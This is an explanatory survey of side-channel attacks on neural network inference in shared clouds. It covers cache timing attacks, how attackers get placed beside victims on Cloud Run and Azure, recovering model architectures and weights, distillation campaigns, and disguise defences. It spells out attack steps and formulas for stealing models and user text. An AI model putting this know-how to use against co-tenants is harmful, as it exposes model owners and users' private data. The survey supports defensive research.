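# Confidential neural network inference on shared hardware: attacks by co-located users and defences against them

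## How neural network inference runs on shared machines, and what is secret in it

Neural network inference uses a trained network to turn an input into an answer, such as a label for a photograph or the next sentence of a chat. Much of it runs in cloud data centres, on machines that serve several customers at once. The operating system and the hardware stop one customer's program from reading another's memory, but the programs still compete for the same processor, memory and links. An attacker whose program times its own operations can therefore sometimes work out which model another customer is running, what layers it has, or what a user has just typed into it.

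An unintended signal of this kind is a *side channel*. A *tenant* is a customer whose work runs on hardware shared with other customers. A tenant who reads a side channel without special rights on the machine is a *co-located attacker*. Researchers on confidential inference study how much such an attacker can learn and how much overhead it takes to stop the leak.

### The path of a request

A neural network is a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic and passes the result to the next. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication by *weights*, numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. The numbers passed between layers are *activations*, and they change with every input. Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary.

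When a customer sends a question to a language model in the cloud, their software encrypts it with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. In a standard service, the provider decrypts the question on arrival. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), an industry whitepaper, also describes a stricter design, in which the question is decrypted only inside a region of the machine that the hardware shields from all other software. In both designs the question and the model's weights end up unencrypted somewhere, because the arithmetic is done on the actual numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed of AI inference.

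The CPU then prepares the input by decompressing a photograph or video frame into pixels, or by splitting text into tokens. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps in vLLM, an open-source serving engine, as it stood in August 2025. The engine puts the request in a queue. In each round, a scheduler picks the requests to advance, the CPU copies their token numbers to the GPU, and the GPU runs them through all the layers in one *forward pass*. vLLM joins the tokens of all the chosen requests into one long sequence, with masks that keep each request from using the others' tokens, so a single pass can process requests from different users. The engine uses the result to pick the next token for each request, the CPU looks up the token's text, the user sees another fragment of the answer, and the next round begins.

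Language model inference has two phases. In *prefill*, the GPU processes every token of the prompt, so a longer prompt takes more work and users wait longer for the first word. In *decoding*, the GPU processes only the newest token at each step, because it has stored intermediate results for all the earlier ones in the KV cache.

The GPU does nearly all of the arithmetic, but the text goes through the CPU on the way in and on the way out. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detokenization Leaks* that the weights typically stay on the GPU, while the table that turns token numbers back into text sits on the CPU side, and that each different token causes a read at a different place in that table. Protecting the conversation therefore requires protecting both processors.

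### What is secret, and whose secret it is

*Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between the owners of the data, the model and the platform. These may be three different parties with no reason to trust one another. For example, a hospital might send scans to a start-up's model running in a third company's data centre.

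An attacker could steal the architecture and the weights of the start-up's model. The *architecture* is the number and kinds of layers, their sizes and the connections between them. The weights are the numerical values learned in training. An attacker with only the architecture cannot run the model, but can train an imitation with much less trial and error and prepare other attacks, such as inputs built to fool the model. An attacker who also has the weights has the complete model and can sell the same service without having paid to develop it. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, put the cost of training models on the scale of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. They add that weights can retain traces of the training data, so a stolen medical model may expose patients who never used it.

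Many tenants run a public model, or a version of one that they have trained further on their own data, so not every model has a secret architecture or secret weights. *gKSM* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the popular public model Qwen3-8B with variants that others had published, and found that sharing the common base would save between 15.2% and 81.6% of the GPU memory. The valuable part of such a variant, to a tenant who serves it, may be its difference from the base. If a tenant serves the public model unchanged, the only secrets are the users' data and the pattern of use.

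The input and the output belong to the user and may be medical scans, financial records or drafts of confidential letters. A leak of this data is hard to repair. Unlike a company that can train a successor to a stolen model, a patient cannot make a disclosed diagnosis private again.

The secrets also include facts about usage, such as the length of a prompt, the number of tokens in the answer, how often requests arrive, and which model handles them. These facts are often harmless, but a competitor can tell from request rates how much business a service is doing, and an eavesdropper with a short list of guesses about a prompt or answer can use its length to narrow them down. Usage is the hardest of the secrets to hide because it directly affects how much work the machine does. Both the user and the service operator have an interest in keeping it secret.

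### Why providers share the hardware

Dedicated machines would remove most of this problem, but providers avoid relying on them because of the cost. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, 94.1% of 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. GPUs are underused outside Alibaba too, and *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) cites utilisation as low as 10% for inference. Even a busy model often cannot use a GPU's full capacity. In Alibaba traces that Gao and colleagues analysed, one model instance used only about 20% of the GPU's computing capacity at its peak, while its weights constantly occupied GPU memory.

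The obvious economy is to give a GPU only to models that have a request in progress. Xiang and colleagues show why this saves less than one might hope. If requests for each of M models arrive at random at a rate λ, and each takes a time T to serve, the expected number of models busy at any moment is

E[m] = M · (1 − e^(−λT)).

At the measured values of λ = 0.037 requests per second and T = 16.79 seconds, about 46 of every 100 models are busy at once, although all hundred together receive fewer than four requests per second. The Aegaeon system therefore switches a GPU from one model to another between tokens, without waiting for an answer to finish. It fits up to seven models on a GPU. In Alibaba's marketplace, it cut the number of GPUs for the models it served from 1,192 to 213, an 82% saving that an operator would need a strong reason to give up.

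Tenants can share resources at every stage of a request's path. On the CPU side, they share main memory and the last level of cache, a small, fast memory described below. The link between CPU and GPU carries the model's weights, several to tens of gigabytes, when the model starts, and smaller transfers with each later request. On the GPU, tenants may share computing units, memory and caches. The serving software is shared too, since one queue and one forward pass can hold many users' requests. Each of these resources can leak information in its own way, and an attacker who can only send prompts can reach fewer of them than one who can run programs on the machine.

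### Reading a cache with a stopwatch

The CPU cache is the simplest and best-studied example. Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches. Typically each core, or independent processing unit, has its own small caches, and all the cores share one larger *last-level cache*. Data moves in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes. A read returns quickly if the data is in the cache (a *hit*); otherwise the processor fetches it from main memory (a *miss*).

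Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, measured the gap in 2014 on an ordinary desktop processor. Reads from the fastest cache took 44 clock cycles, including measurement overhead, and more than 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290. They set a threshold of 120 cycles to distinguish cache reads from main memory reads. Any program can make this measurement without special privileges.

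Their attack, Flush+Reload, applies when attacker and victim share pages of memory, the blocks (usually of 4 kilobytes) in which an operating system hands memory out. Sharing of this kind is common and normally safe. If two programs use the same code library, the system keeps one copy and lets both read it, and neither can alter the other's view. The attacker picks one line in the shared page and repeats three steps:

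1. Flush the line out of every cache, with an instruction that exists for the purpose.
2. Wait briefly.
3. Read the line again and time the read.

A fast read means somebody else used the line during the wait. A shorter wait gives finer timing, but the attacker is more likely to miss an access by the victim because it overlaps the attacker's read.

How much an attacker learns this way depends on the victim's code. Yarom and Falkner attacked an encryption program that went through its secret key bit by bit and ran an extra multiplication only when the bit was 1. By watching the cache lines that held the relevant code, they recovered on average 96.7% of the key's bits from a single signature or decryption, with attacker and victim in separate virtual machines on an otherwise idle computer. They inferred the bits without reading the key itself, from the program's *access pattern*, the sequence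 of memory addresses it touches, which depended on the key. Encrypting the contents of memory would not have helped, since the program would still have touched the same addresses.

Cloud providers have largely closed this route between customers. Flush+Reload between virtual machines depends on software that merges identical memory pages to save space, and *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that clouds disable such merging across customers. Programs within one operating system still share library code by default, and Weiss and colleagues rely on this in their attack from an unprivileged program on the victim's own computer.

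Saving memory is still a reason to merge pages, though. Gao and colleagues propose a system that merges identical pages of GPU memory across the separate model instances on a GPU, which cuts memory use by 59.8%. It also skips the transfer of weights that are already in GPU memory. In principle, a tenant whose model loads unusually fast could infer that a neighbour is running the same one. This attack is inferred from the design and has not been demonstrated, but merged pages on CPUs have leaked information through timing in a similar way.

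Prime+Probe needs shared cache space but not shared pages. A cache consists of *sets*, each with room for a fixed number of lines, and each address can go into only one set. The attacker fills a set with their own lines (prime), waits, and then times reading them back (probe). If the read is slow, someone else's data has pushed out one of the attacker's lines. The signal is less precise than Flush+Reload's because many addresses map to the same set. The attacker learns only that someone accessed one of them, and on a busy server that may be a third tenant rather than the victim.

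For some years cloud operators considered attacks through the shared last-level cache too noisy to matter, and an Amazon security whitepaper ruled them out as impractical. Zhao and colleagues carried out such an attack on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service that runs customers' programs in short-lived containers. The server processors most common there have up to 57,344 last-level cache sets, and an attacker does not know in advance which of their own addresses fall into which set. Existing methods would have needed at least 14.6 hours to work this out for the whole cache, while theirs took 2.4 minutes on average. Once they had a container on the same machine as the victim, the complete attack took about 19 seconds and recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a secret number used to make digital signatures. The victim was running signing software with a known weakness, so the experiment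 shows that the channel works between tenants of a production cloud, but not how much a neural network would leak through it.

### Side channels and query attacks

A better-known way to steal from a model is a *query attack*, in which the attacker uses the service's normal interface and learns from the content of the answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer of weights from each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to mathematically equivalent rearrangements, for less than $20 in queries. More often, the attacker trains a new model on the answers rather than trying to recover weights. Training on another model's answers is known as distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent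 accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses six companies of the practice.

None of this requires shared hardware. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) stresses that the operators manipulated their own exchanges with the model, and did not break encryption or reach stored conversations. The same queries would have worked if each customer had a private data centre, and partitioning a cache or a GPU would not stop them. Providers have to look for suspicious accounts and limit what the answers contain.

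The two kinds of attack also threaten different people. Distillation and the attack by Carlini and colleagues take something from the model's owner, whereas a side channel can expose both the owner and the user, including a user who has never dealt with the attacker. The distinction is less clear when an attacker sends ordinary prompts but measures how quickly the answers come back. If the delay depends on what another customer asked earlier, the information comes from a shared resource, and the attack is a side channel even though it uses the public interface.

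## What co-location means and how an attacker obtains it

Two tenants are co-located when they share hardware or software and one can measure the effect of the other's use. What the attacker can measure depends on what the two share, which varies widely.

| Degree | What the tenants share | Attacks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | Buildings and network, but no processor or memory | None of the timing attacks on inference; it is only a starting point for getting closer |
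| Same host | Main memory and, often, the last-level cache | Cache attacks on a model's layers or a user's tokens |
| Same core | The core's private caches and arithmetic units, at once or by turns | The most finely detailed CPU attacks |
| Same GPU by turns | The GPU's memory system and scheduler | Recognising a neighbour's model from delays on the GPU |
| Separate partitions of one GPU | Whatever the partitioning leaves undivided, such as a link or a driver | Attacks across partition boundaries |
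| Same serving engine | The queue, the forward pass and sometimes the KV cache | Learning from response times what another user asked |
| Same account | Everything that the provider separates only by account | Prompt-cache attacks that survive isolation between accounts |

Each row does not necessarily include the access described in the row above it. For example, a user of a shared serving engine shares a queue with the victim but cannot run programs on the machine, while a tenant in the next GPU partition can run programs but does not share a queue with the victim.

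Tenants on the same host do not always share its last-level cache. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, in which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes its own servers, explains that sharing depends on the size of the instance, or rented virtual machine. On a typical Intel server with two processors, an instance half the largest size has a last-level cache to itself, while smaller ones may share one. Sharing a core is less common, because AWS never runs two customers on one core at the same moment. Its low-cost "burstable" instances can take turns on a core, and at each switch the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, clears what the previous customer left there.

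### Neighbours, operators and intruders

A co-located attacker can do only what any customer can. A *privileged attacker* controls the operating system or hypervisor that the victim's program runs on, and can repeatedly interrupt the program, choose what else runs on its core and keep other tenants away. This gives them a much cleaner signal than a co-located attacker gets. A physical intruder can attach probes to the machine's memory or measure its power use, but must first get into the building.

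A dishonest operator can always start a spy program beside the victim, so any attack that works for a tenant also works for the operator, but a tenant may be unable to use an attack that needs the operator's powers. The two kinds of attacker also require different defences. AWS states that its server design rules out administrator access to servers in EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. This would protect against privileged attackers, but it would not stop another tenant on the same server from timing a cache.

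Weiss and colleagues' spy is harder to classify because it runs on the victim's own computer rather than on rented hardware. It still makes sense to treat it as a co-located attacker, since it is an unprivileged program that shares hardware with the victim. Its owner has to trick a person into installing it, rather than get a cloud provider to place it on the victim's machine. A malicious browser extension would be in a similar position, though browsers restrict the clocks it can read. An extension with permission to read the pages a user visits doesn't need a side channel, because it can copy the chat directly.

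A reseller may serve thousands of strangers through one account, and a provider that treats each account as a single tenant will not isolate those strangers from each other.

Containers that share a GPU driver, the system software that operates the GPU, are a third borderline case. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU. They gave each tenant a separate container and a separate partition under Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's scheme for dividing one GPU in hardware. Both containers still depended on one driver, and a spy in one could tell from its own delays when the other was keeping the driver busy. NVIDIA sells software that gives each tenant its own driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as the GH200's. The researchers modified a driver to work out how the hardware behaves, which requires full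 control of a test machine. The attack itself needs no administrator rights, so the spy is a co-located attacker, although NVIDIA does not consider the leak a security issue.

### Landing beside a chosen victim

An attacker can share a serving engine with another user by signing up for the same service. Sharing a host is harder, because the cloud's scheduler assigns customers' work to machines by rules that providers do not publish.

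Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues first showed, in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), that an attacker could achieve co-location with a chosen target. They mapped Amazon's EC2 cloud by probing its network, used the map to estimate where a target was running, and launched virtual machines until one landed on the same host. Those probes no longer work, because providers now give each customer a private virtual network. Data centres have also grown, which lowers the odds of landing on the target's host by chance.

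*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) supplies a yardstick for these odds. Suppose the victim occupies v of N machines and the cloud places each of the attacker's a instances at random. The probability that at least one lands beside the victim is

1 − (1 − v/N)^a.

With one victim machine among 1,000, the attacker needs 693 instances for an even chance of co-location. If a way of launching instances achieves co-location more often than the formula predicts, the placement policy has a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

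The recent evidence comes from *serverless* platforms, where a customer uploads a program and the provider decides how many copies to run and where. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, studied Google Cloud Run. They first needed a way to tell machines apart, and found it in the timestamp counter, a register that starts at zero when a machine boots and then ticks at a fixed rate. Any program can read it. If the reading is tsc, the tick rate is f and the current time is T_w, the machine booted at

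T_boot = T_w − tsc / f.

On a 2 GHz machine, for instance, a reading of 172.8 trillion means it booted one day ago. Machines rarely boot at the same moment, so two programs that compute the same boot time on the same model of processor are almost certainly on the same machine.

The researchers used this fingerprint to observe how Cloud Run's scheduler places instances. Cloud Run prefers a particular set of hosts for each account, so an attacker who simply launches many instances lands mostly on their own account's hosts and may never share one with the victim. But when one service repeatedly needs many instances within about half an hour, Cloud Run starts to spread them over other hosts. To trigger this, the researchers set up six services and launched 800 instances of each, six times over, at ten-minute intervals. Most of these 28,800 launches were short-lived. The table compares this method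 with a naive launch of 4,800 instances, for two victim accounts in each of three data centres.

| Data centre | Hosts found | Victim instances reached, naive launch | Victim instances reached, repeated launches | Cost of repeated launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 0% and 0% | 97.7% and 99.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 0% and 81.0% | 61.3% and 90.0% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% | $27 |

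The zeros for the naive launch show that Cloud Run's placement is far from random. If the scheduler had spread 4,800 instances at random over the 474 hosts in us-east1, at least one would almost certainly have shared a host with the victim, even if the victim used only one host. Keeping each account on its own set of machines protected victims well until the attacker learned how to get instances onto machines outside their own set. The quoted cost also assumes an established account. Providers often limit a new account to about ten instances per service, and raising the limit can take months of steady use. Google classed the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

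Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, did something similar on Microsoft's Azure Functions. They needed only one attacking account, because Azure did not confine an account to particular machines. They deployed 64 small applications and sent each a burst of requests. In all five attempts, at least one application ran on the same machine as the victim, and the 64 applications together ran on an average of 230 machines. The whole project on Azure, including the study of the scheduler, cost less than $25. Five attempts in one region is a small sample, but the successes were probably not luck. Microsoft did not class the issue as a vulnerability, saying that it already has defences against side channels.

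Shao and colleagues also simulated several schedulers. A fully random scheduler was unsafe, because an attacker with enough functions eventually covers the cluster. A scheduler that groups programs by the software packages they need was worse in one respect, because an attacker who requested the same packages as the victim succeeded almost every time. The researchers' own scheduler, Double-Dip, did better by deliberately keeping customers apart. It reuses machines where a customer is already active and otherwise picks the machine with the fewest different customers. Against 50 attacking accounts, it held the success rate to 30.6%, compared with 100% for a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's.

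Both teams placed small CPU programs on the same machines as victims they had set up themselves. Neither team tried to get a share of a GPU that a particular customer was using. GPUs are scarcer than CPUs and much more expensive to rent, so we can't infer much from the teams' success rates or $25 costs about how often such an attempt would succeed or what it would cost.

### Are these attacks practical?

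Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* that cloud vendors, besides having doubts about noise, question whether an attacker can get onto the right machine. Large customers can avoid co-location by renting whole machines.

The Cloud Run and Azure studies show that placement is achievable, at least for an attacker who has studied the scheduler. The doubt about noise is better founded. In their cache attack on Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues found that other activity touched an average cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet laboratory machine. The best existing method for preparing the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory but only 56.0% in the cloud, and another fell from 98.5% to 3.2%. Running these methods between 3 and 5 in the morning barely helped.

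With their own faster methods, the researchers found a signal despite the noise in 47 of 52 pairs of co-located containers, and only 3% of the bits they recovered were wrong. The channel was therefore still usable, even though noise had made a particular set of techniques fail. The victim's code made the attack easier because it ran a loop of almost constant length, and the researchers could search for that rhythm. Inference code may or may not have such a regular pattern.

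In a *covert channel*, two programs deliberately signal to each other through a shared resource. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) describes one that worked despite noise in the cloud. Its designers corrected errors and scheduled when each side should send. A victim does neither, so a spy should expect to get less data from a shared cache than a covert channel can carry.

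Dedicated machines are the strongest of the three points. AWS lets a customer rent a whole host, which keeps other customers off it, but this is much more expensive. For a workload of 30 million short requests a year, Shao and colleagues estimate $17 a month on AWS's serverless platform, against at least $323 for a dedicated host. On Azure the figures are $33 and $444. A large AI company can easily afford the difference, while a small one may not bother. A dedicated host excludes only the cloud's other customers, so if the company serves its own users from one engine, those users are still co-located with one another.

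The difference between laboratory and cloud conditions matters for nearly every accuracy figure in this field. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) reviewed 83 papers on hardware side channels published at leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked for 19 kinds of evaluation flaw and found an average of 5.72 per paper, counting partial flaws. About 37% of the papers did not test resistance to noise, and another 26% tested it only partly. About 17% tested only on highly controlled or simplified systems. Nearly half supplied no code or other material for repeating the work. Of the 83 papers, 73 attacked CPUs and only nine attacked separate GPUs.

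High accuracy on a quiet machine is still good evidence that the leak exists, but it is poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a real service. A defender should take the leak seriously, because better techniques may later make up for the noise, as they did on Cloud Run. The accuracy also applies only to the task tested. An attacker who can tell ten known models apart 95% of the time has not shown that they can recognise an eleventh, or reconstruct a model they have never seen. Of the 25 papers in the review that relied on a classifier for this sort of task, 13 left out some or all of the details needed to reproduce it.

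None of these studies documents an attack of this kind in the wild. In the Cloud Run and Azure experiments, the victims belonged to the researchers. The absence of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since criminals have had since 2009 to try the basic idea, though they may well have found stolen passwords and badly configured servers easier. But it is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary break-in. An attacker who times reads of their own memory never opens the victim's files, so there may be no record of unauthorised access. The thousands of launches beforehand are probably the most visible part of the attack, and a provider could notice them if it looked.

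## What shared caches reveal about the model

Most companies define their neural networks in a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which calls standard functions to do the arithmetic. The model's layers determine which functions run, in what order and how many times, and this sequence normally stays the same from one input to the next. The popular frameworks are open source, so anyone can find out where each function's code sits in memory. A co-located attacker who monitors the corresponding cache lines can track which layer of a neighbour's model is running.

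The best-known attacks of this kind date from 2018 to 2020 and targeted image and malware classifiers. The most detailed one required the model's arithmetic to run on a CPU. The attacks are outdated now that GPUs do most of this work, but they show most clearly how a shared cache leaks information about a model.

### Counting the blocks of a matrix

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack that infers the sizes of a model's layers as well as their order. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same processor as the victim but on a different core, so the last-level cache is the only cache they share.

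The attack works because most of the arithmetic in these models is matrix multiplication. A *convolutional* layer, the main kind in image models, slides small grids of weights, or filters, across a picture and computes one number at each position. Software commonly rearranges this into a multiplication of two large matrices, whose sizes depend on three numbers:

- m, the number of positions each filter visits;
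- k, the number of weights in one filter;
- n, the number of filters.

An attacker who learns m, k and n for every layer knows most of the architecture.

Large matrices do not fit in the cache, so OpenBLAS, the open-source library that Yan and colleagues studied, cuts them into blocks and loops over them. On their machine, it processed m in blocks of 512 and k in blocks of 256, and it copied the part of the data that depends on n in strips of 24. These constants are in the public code. The attacker checked one cache line in each of two copying functions every 2,000 clock cycles and counted the calls.

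Counting alone would give m only to the nearest 512. But OpenBLAS does not leave a small remainder for the last block. It divides what is left equally between the last two, and the attacker can estimate their size from how long they take. If there are c blocks, and the last one takes time t_last where a full one takes t_full, then

m = (c − 2) × 512 + 2 × (t_last / t_full) × 512.

The same formula with 256 in place of 512 gives k.

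Take a layer with 64 filters that visit 56 × 56 positions. Each filter is 3 × 3 and covers 64 channels, which are the outputs of the 64 filters in the layer before. With perfect timing, the attacker would get these results:

| Dimension | True value | What the attacker observes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 3,136 | 7 blocks, the last two taking 56.25% as long as a full one | 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136 |
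| k | 576 | 3 blocks, the last two taking 62.5% as long as a full one | 1 × 256 + 2 × 0.625 × 256 = 576 |
| n | 64 | 3 strips of up to 24 | Between 49 and 72 |

The researchers assumed that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, which leaves 64 as the only possible value of n. Dividing k by the 64 channels gives 9 weights per channel, so the filters must be 3 × 3.

The formula fails when m or k is no more than twice the block size, because there is no full block to compare with. The attacker then gets only a range. In one layer of ResNet-50, a standard image model, m was 784, and the attack placed it between 524 and 1,536. The attack had estimated m in the neighbouring layer as 3,072, and m can shrink between layers only by a factor that is a square number. Dividing 3,072 by 4 is the only such reduction that gives a result within the range, so the picture's width and height must have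 halved.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Yan and colleagues report how many candidate architectures remained for ResNet-50 and for VGG-16, an older image model. They tested OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL library.

| Attack | Candidates for VGG-16 | Candidates for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 5.4 × 10¹² | More than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
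| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting figures assume that the attacker knows the number and types of layers, and they count repeated layers only once. The 2018 draft counted all 16 layers of VGG-16, which put its starting figure above 10³⁵, but the attack still left the same 16 candidates.

To find the right candidate, the attacker has to train each one and see which performs like the original. At two GPU-days per network and the cloud prices of the time, the estimated cost was about $2,000 for 16 candidates and $74,000 for 512.

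Prime+Probe could not follow the different code that MKL uses for small matrices, as the table's bottom right corner shows. This failure matters because an attacker needs Prime+Probe in clouds that do not merge customers' memory pages. The test conditions were also easy, with attacker and victim running under one operating system on a four-core workstation and the victim using a single thread.

### Recognising a model and reconstructing one

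Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*, recovered less detail. Their attack, DeepRecon, uses Flush+Reload on TensorFlow's functions to count eight attributes of a model, such as its convolutional layers, its pooling layers and the points where branches merge. They tested it on 13 image architectures. For ResNet-50, whose eight counts add up to about 170, a single run contained 2.3 errors on average. Classifiers trained on such counts identified the right architecture among the 13 about 90% of the time on average, and the best classifier made no mistakes.

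DeepRecon does not measure layer sizes, so it is better at recognising a known architecture than at reconstructing a new one. Its advantage is that it works even when a GPU does the arithmetic, because the CPU still calls TensorFlow's functions.

The same group then targeted new architectures in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2020). They recorded how long each operation took as well as which operations ran, because the list of operations alone does not fully determine the network. For example, an addition shows that two branches meet, but not where they split. They generated every network consistent with the list, then eliminated those whose layer sizes did not fit the timings.

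For MalConv, a malware detector with an unusual way of preparing its input, this reduced 20 candidates to one. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by automated search, it reduced 180,224 to one. Both reconstructions were exactly right. The attacker needed to know in advance the framework version, timings from similar hardware and, for ProxylessNAS-CPU, the set of building blocks that the search chose from. The attack also relies on shared memory pages, which limits its use by one cloud customer against another.

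Later attacks needed fewer conditions to work. GANRED, by Liu and Srivastava (2020), uses Prime+Probe, so it needs no shared pages, and the attacker doesn't have to study the library's code. *DeepCache*, by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), attacks models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. Such a program calls no libraries while it runs, so the attacker has no familiar functions to watch (Black Hat slides, 2024). DeepCache was still highly accurate through both a core's private cache and the last-level cache. Compiling a model makes the attack harder to prepare but does not remove the leak.

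GPUs are a bigger obstacle. *I Know What You Said* (2025) points out that a separate GPU has its own caches and ordinary CPU cache attacks cannot probe its memory. An attacker therefore cannot count matrix blocks as Yan and colleagues did when a GPU does the multiplication, although another user of the same GPU may recognise a model by other means. Recent CPU cache attacks on language models, including that of Weiss and colleagues, target users' text instead of the model.

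### Why weights are harder to steal

A program that multiplies by 0.3 runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses as one that multiplies by 0.7. The DeepRecon researchers checked this by varying weights and inputs while recording which lines of TensorFlow's code ran. The matrix multiplication ran the same code each time, and they could recover neither weights nor inputs. They suspected that this limit applies to all cache attacks that monitor a network's instructions.

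In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) found an exception outside the multiplication. Each *neuron* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an *activation function*. Many activation functions use the exponential, exp(x), and common implementations of exp run different code for different ranges of x. In the version the researchers attacked, exp(x) is too large to store when x is above about 88.72, so the function returns early, after 17 instructions.

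An attacker who can tell which route the code took can solve for the weights. Suppose a neuron has one input, one secret weight and no bias. The attacker adjusts the input until exp is on the border between its normal route and the early exit. If this happens at an input of 3.2164, the weight is 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. A neuron with 11 inputs and a bias has 12 unknowns, so the attacker finds 12 sets of inputs that reach a border and solves the resulting equations.

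The researchers tried this on a small network that predicts insurance costs. Its first layer has 100 neurons with 12 unknown values each, and they recovered all 1,200. The average error fell below 1% after 20 search steps per value, although a few estimates were much worse. At 20 steps per value, the attack takes about 24,000 runs of the network, plus some for calibration.

Deeper layers were harder to attack because the attacker cannot feed numbers into them directly and earlier layers restrict what reaches them. In a second test network, whose neurons can output only numbers between 0 and 1, the researchers collected plenty of equations for a second-layer neuron but could not determine the signs needed to solve them.

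A fellow customer could not carry out this attack as it stands, because it requires control of the operating system. The victim ran in an SGX enclave, a hardware-protected region meant to keep secrets even from the machine's operator. The attacker used the operating system to interrupt the enclave after every instruction and so count instructions exactly. Spielman and colleagues believe that a sufficiently precise cache attack might achieve something similar without this control, but they did not demonstrate one. Such an attack would need far finer time resolution than the one by Yan and colleagues, which checked the cache once every 2,000 cycles.

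The attacker must also be able to send the network arbitrary numbers. Scaling inputs to a fixed range first would block the fast version of the attack, and limiting queries would slow it down. Recent Intel processors offer an optional feature, AEX-Notify, that prevents exact instruction counting, but the operator can still see which memory pages an enclave uses.

### What a stolen architecture is worth

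Many architectures are public. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were published a decade ago, so an attacker who discovers that a competitor uses ResNet-50 learns very little.

A new architecture is worth more, because rivals can train it on their own data and still benefit from the design. Hong and colleagues compare the 12 CPU-hours their reconstruction took with the 40,000 GPU-hours of a search from scratch. This comparison exaggerates the attack's advantage, because the 40,000 hours went into an earlier architecture, NASNet. The search for ProxylessNAS reportedly took 200 GPU-hours because it started from an existing design, and a competitor could also start from a published one.

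Identifying a model's architecture can help an attacker even when that architecture is public. Companies often take a public model and retrain only its last few layers. An attacker who recognises the parent model can download the weights of the unchanged layers, and so gets most of the model without extracting any weights through the cache. If the company has retrained every layer, the parent's weights are only a starting point.

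An attacker may also want the architecture in order to fool the model. The DeepRecon paper gives the example of a malware writer who wants to get past an antivirus program based on a neural network. Repeatedly submitting test files to the program might attract attention, but someone who knows the architecture can train a similar network and test the files on it privately.

These attacks therefore mainly harm companies with an original design and companies whose security depends on attackers not having a copy to practise on. Model owners can also benefit from the leak. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) uses it to check whether a suspect model has a copied architecture.

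### Disguising the computation

A model's owner can try to mislead the attacker without any change by the cloud provider. The DeepRecon paper tested two ways of doing this. The first ran a tiny decoy network beside ResNet-50, so that the attacker saw function calls from both. The errors in the attacker's counts rose from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211, depending on the decoy, and inference took 33% to 47% longer. The second, which split some of ResNet-50's paths into several alternatives and chose among them at random, worked less well. With 3 of the network's 16 blocks disguised in this way, inference took 34% longer but the errors rose only to 29.

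Those figures are for an attacker who does not adapt. In their 2020 paper, the same group discuss four disguises and what a more persistent attacker could do about them:

- **Decoy networks.** Over many requests, the attacker can look for the sequence of operations that keeps recurring, and so separate the real network from the decoys.
- **Random padding.** Adding zeros to the matrices hides their true sizes in any one run, but the differences average out over many runs.
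- **Useless operations.** A small number would delay the reconstruction by only a few hours. A large number would delay it more, but would also slow the service badly.
- **Shuffling.** Running independent operations in a different order each time makes the number of candidates grow exponentially. This looks the most promising of the four, though it takes extra memory and the group did not measure how well it works.

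A popular service handles many requests, so an attacker who stays on the same machine can expect to observe enough of them to defeat decoys and padding.

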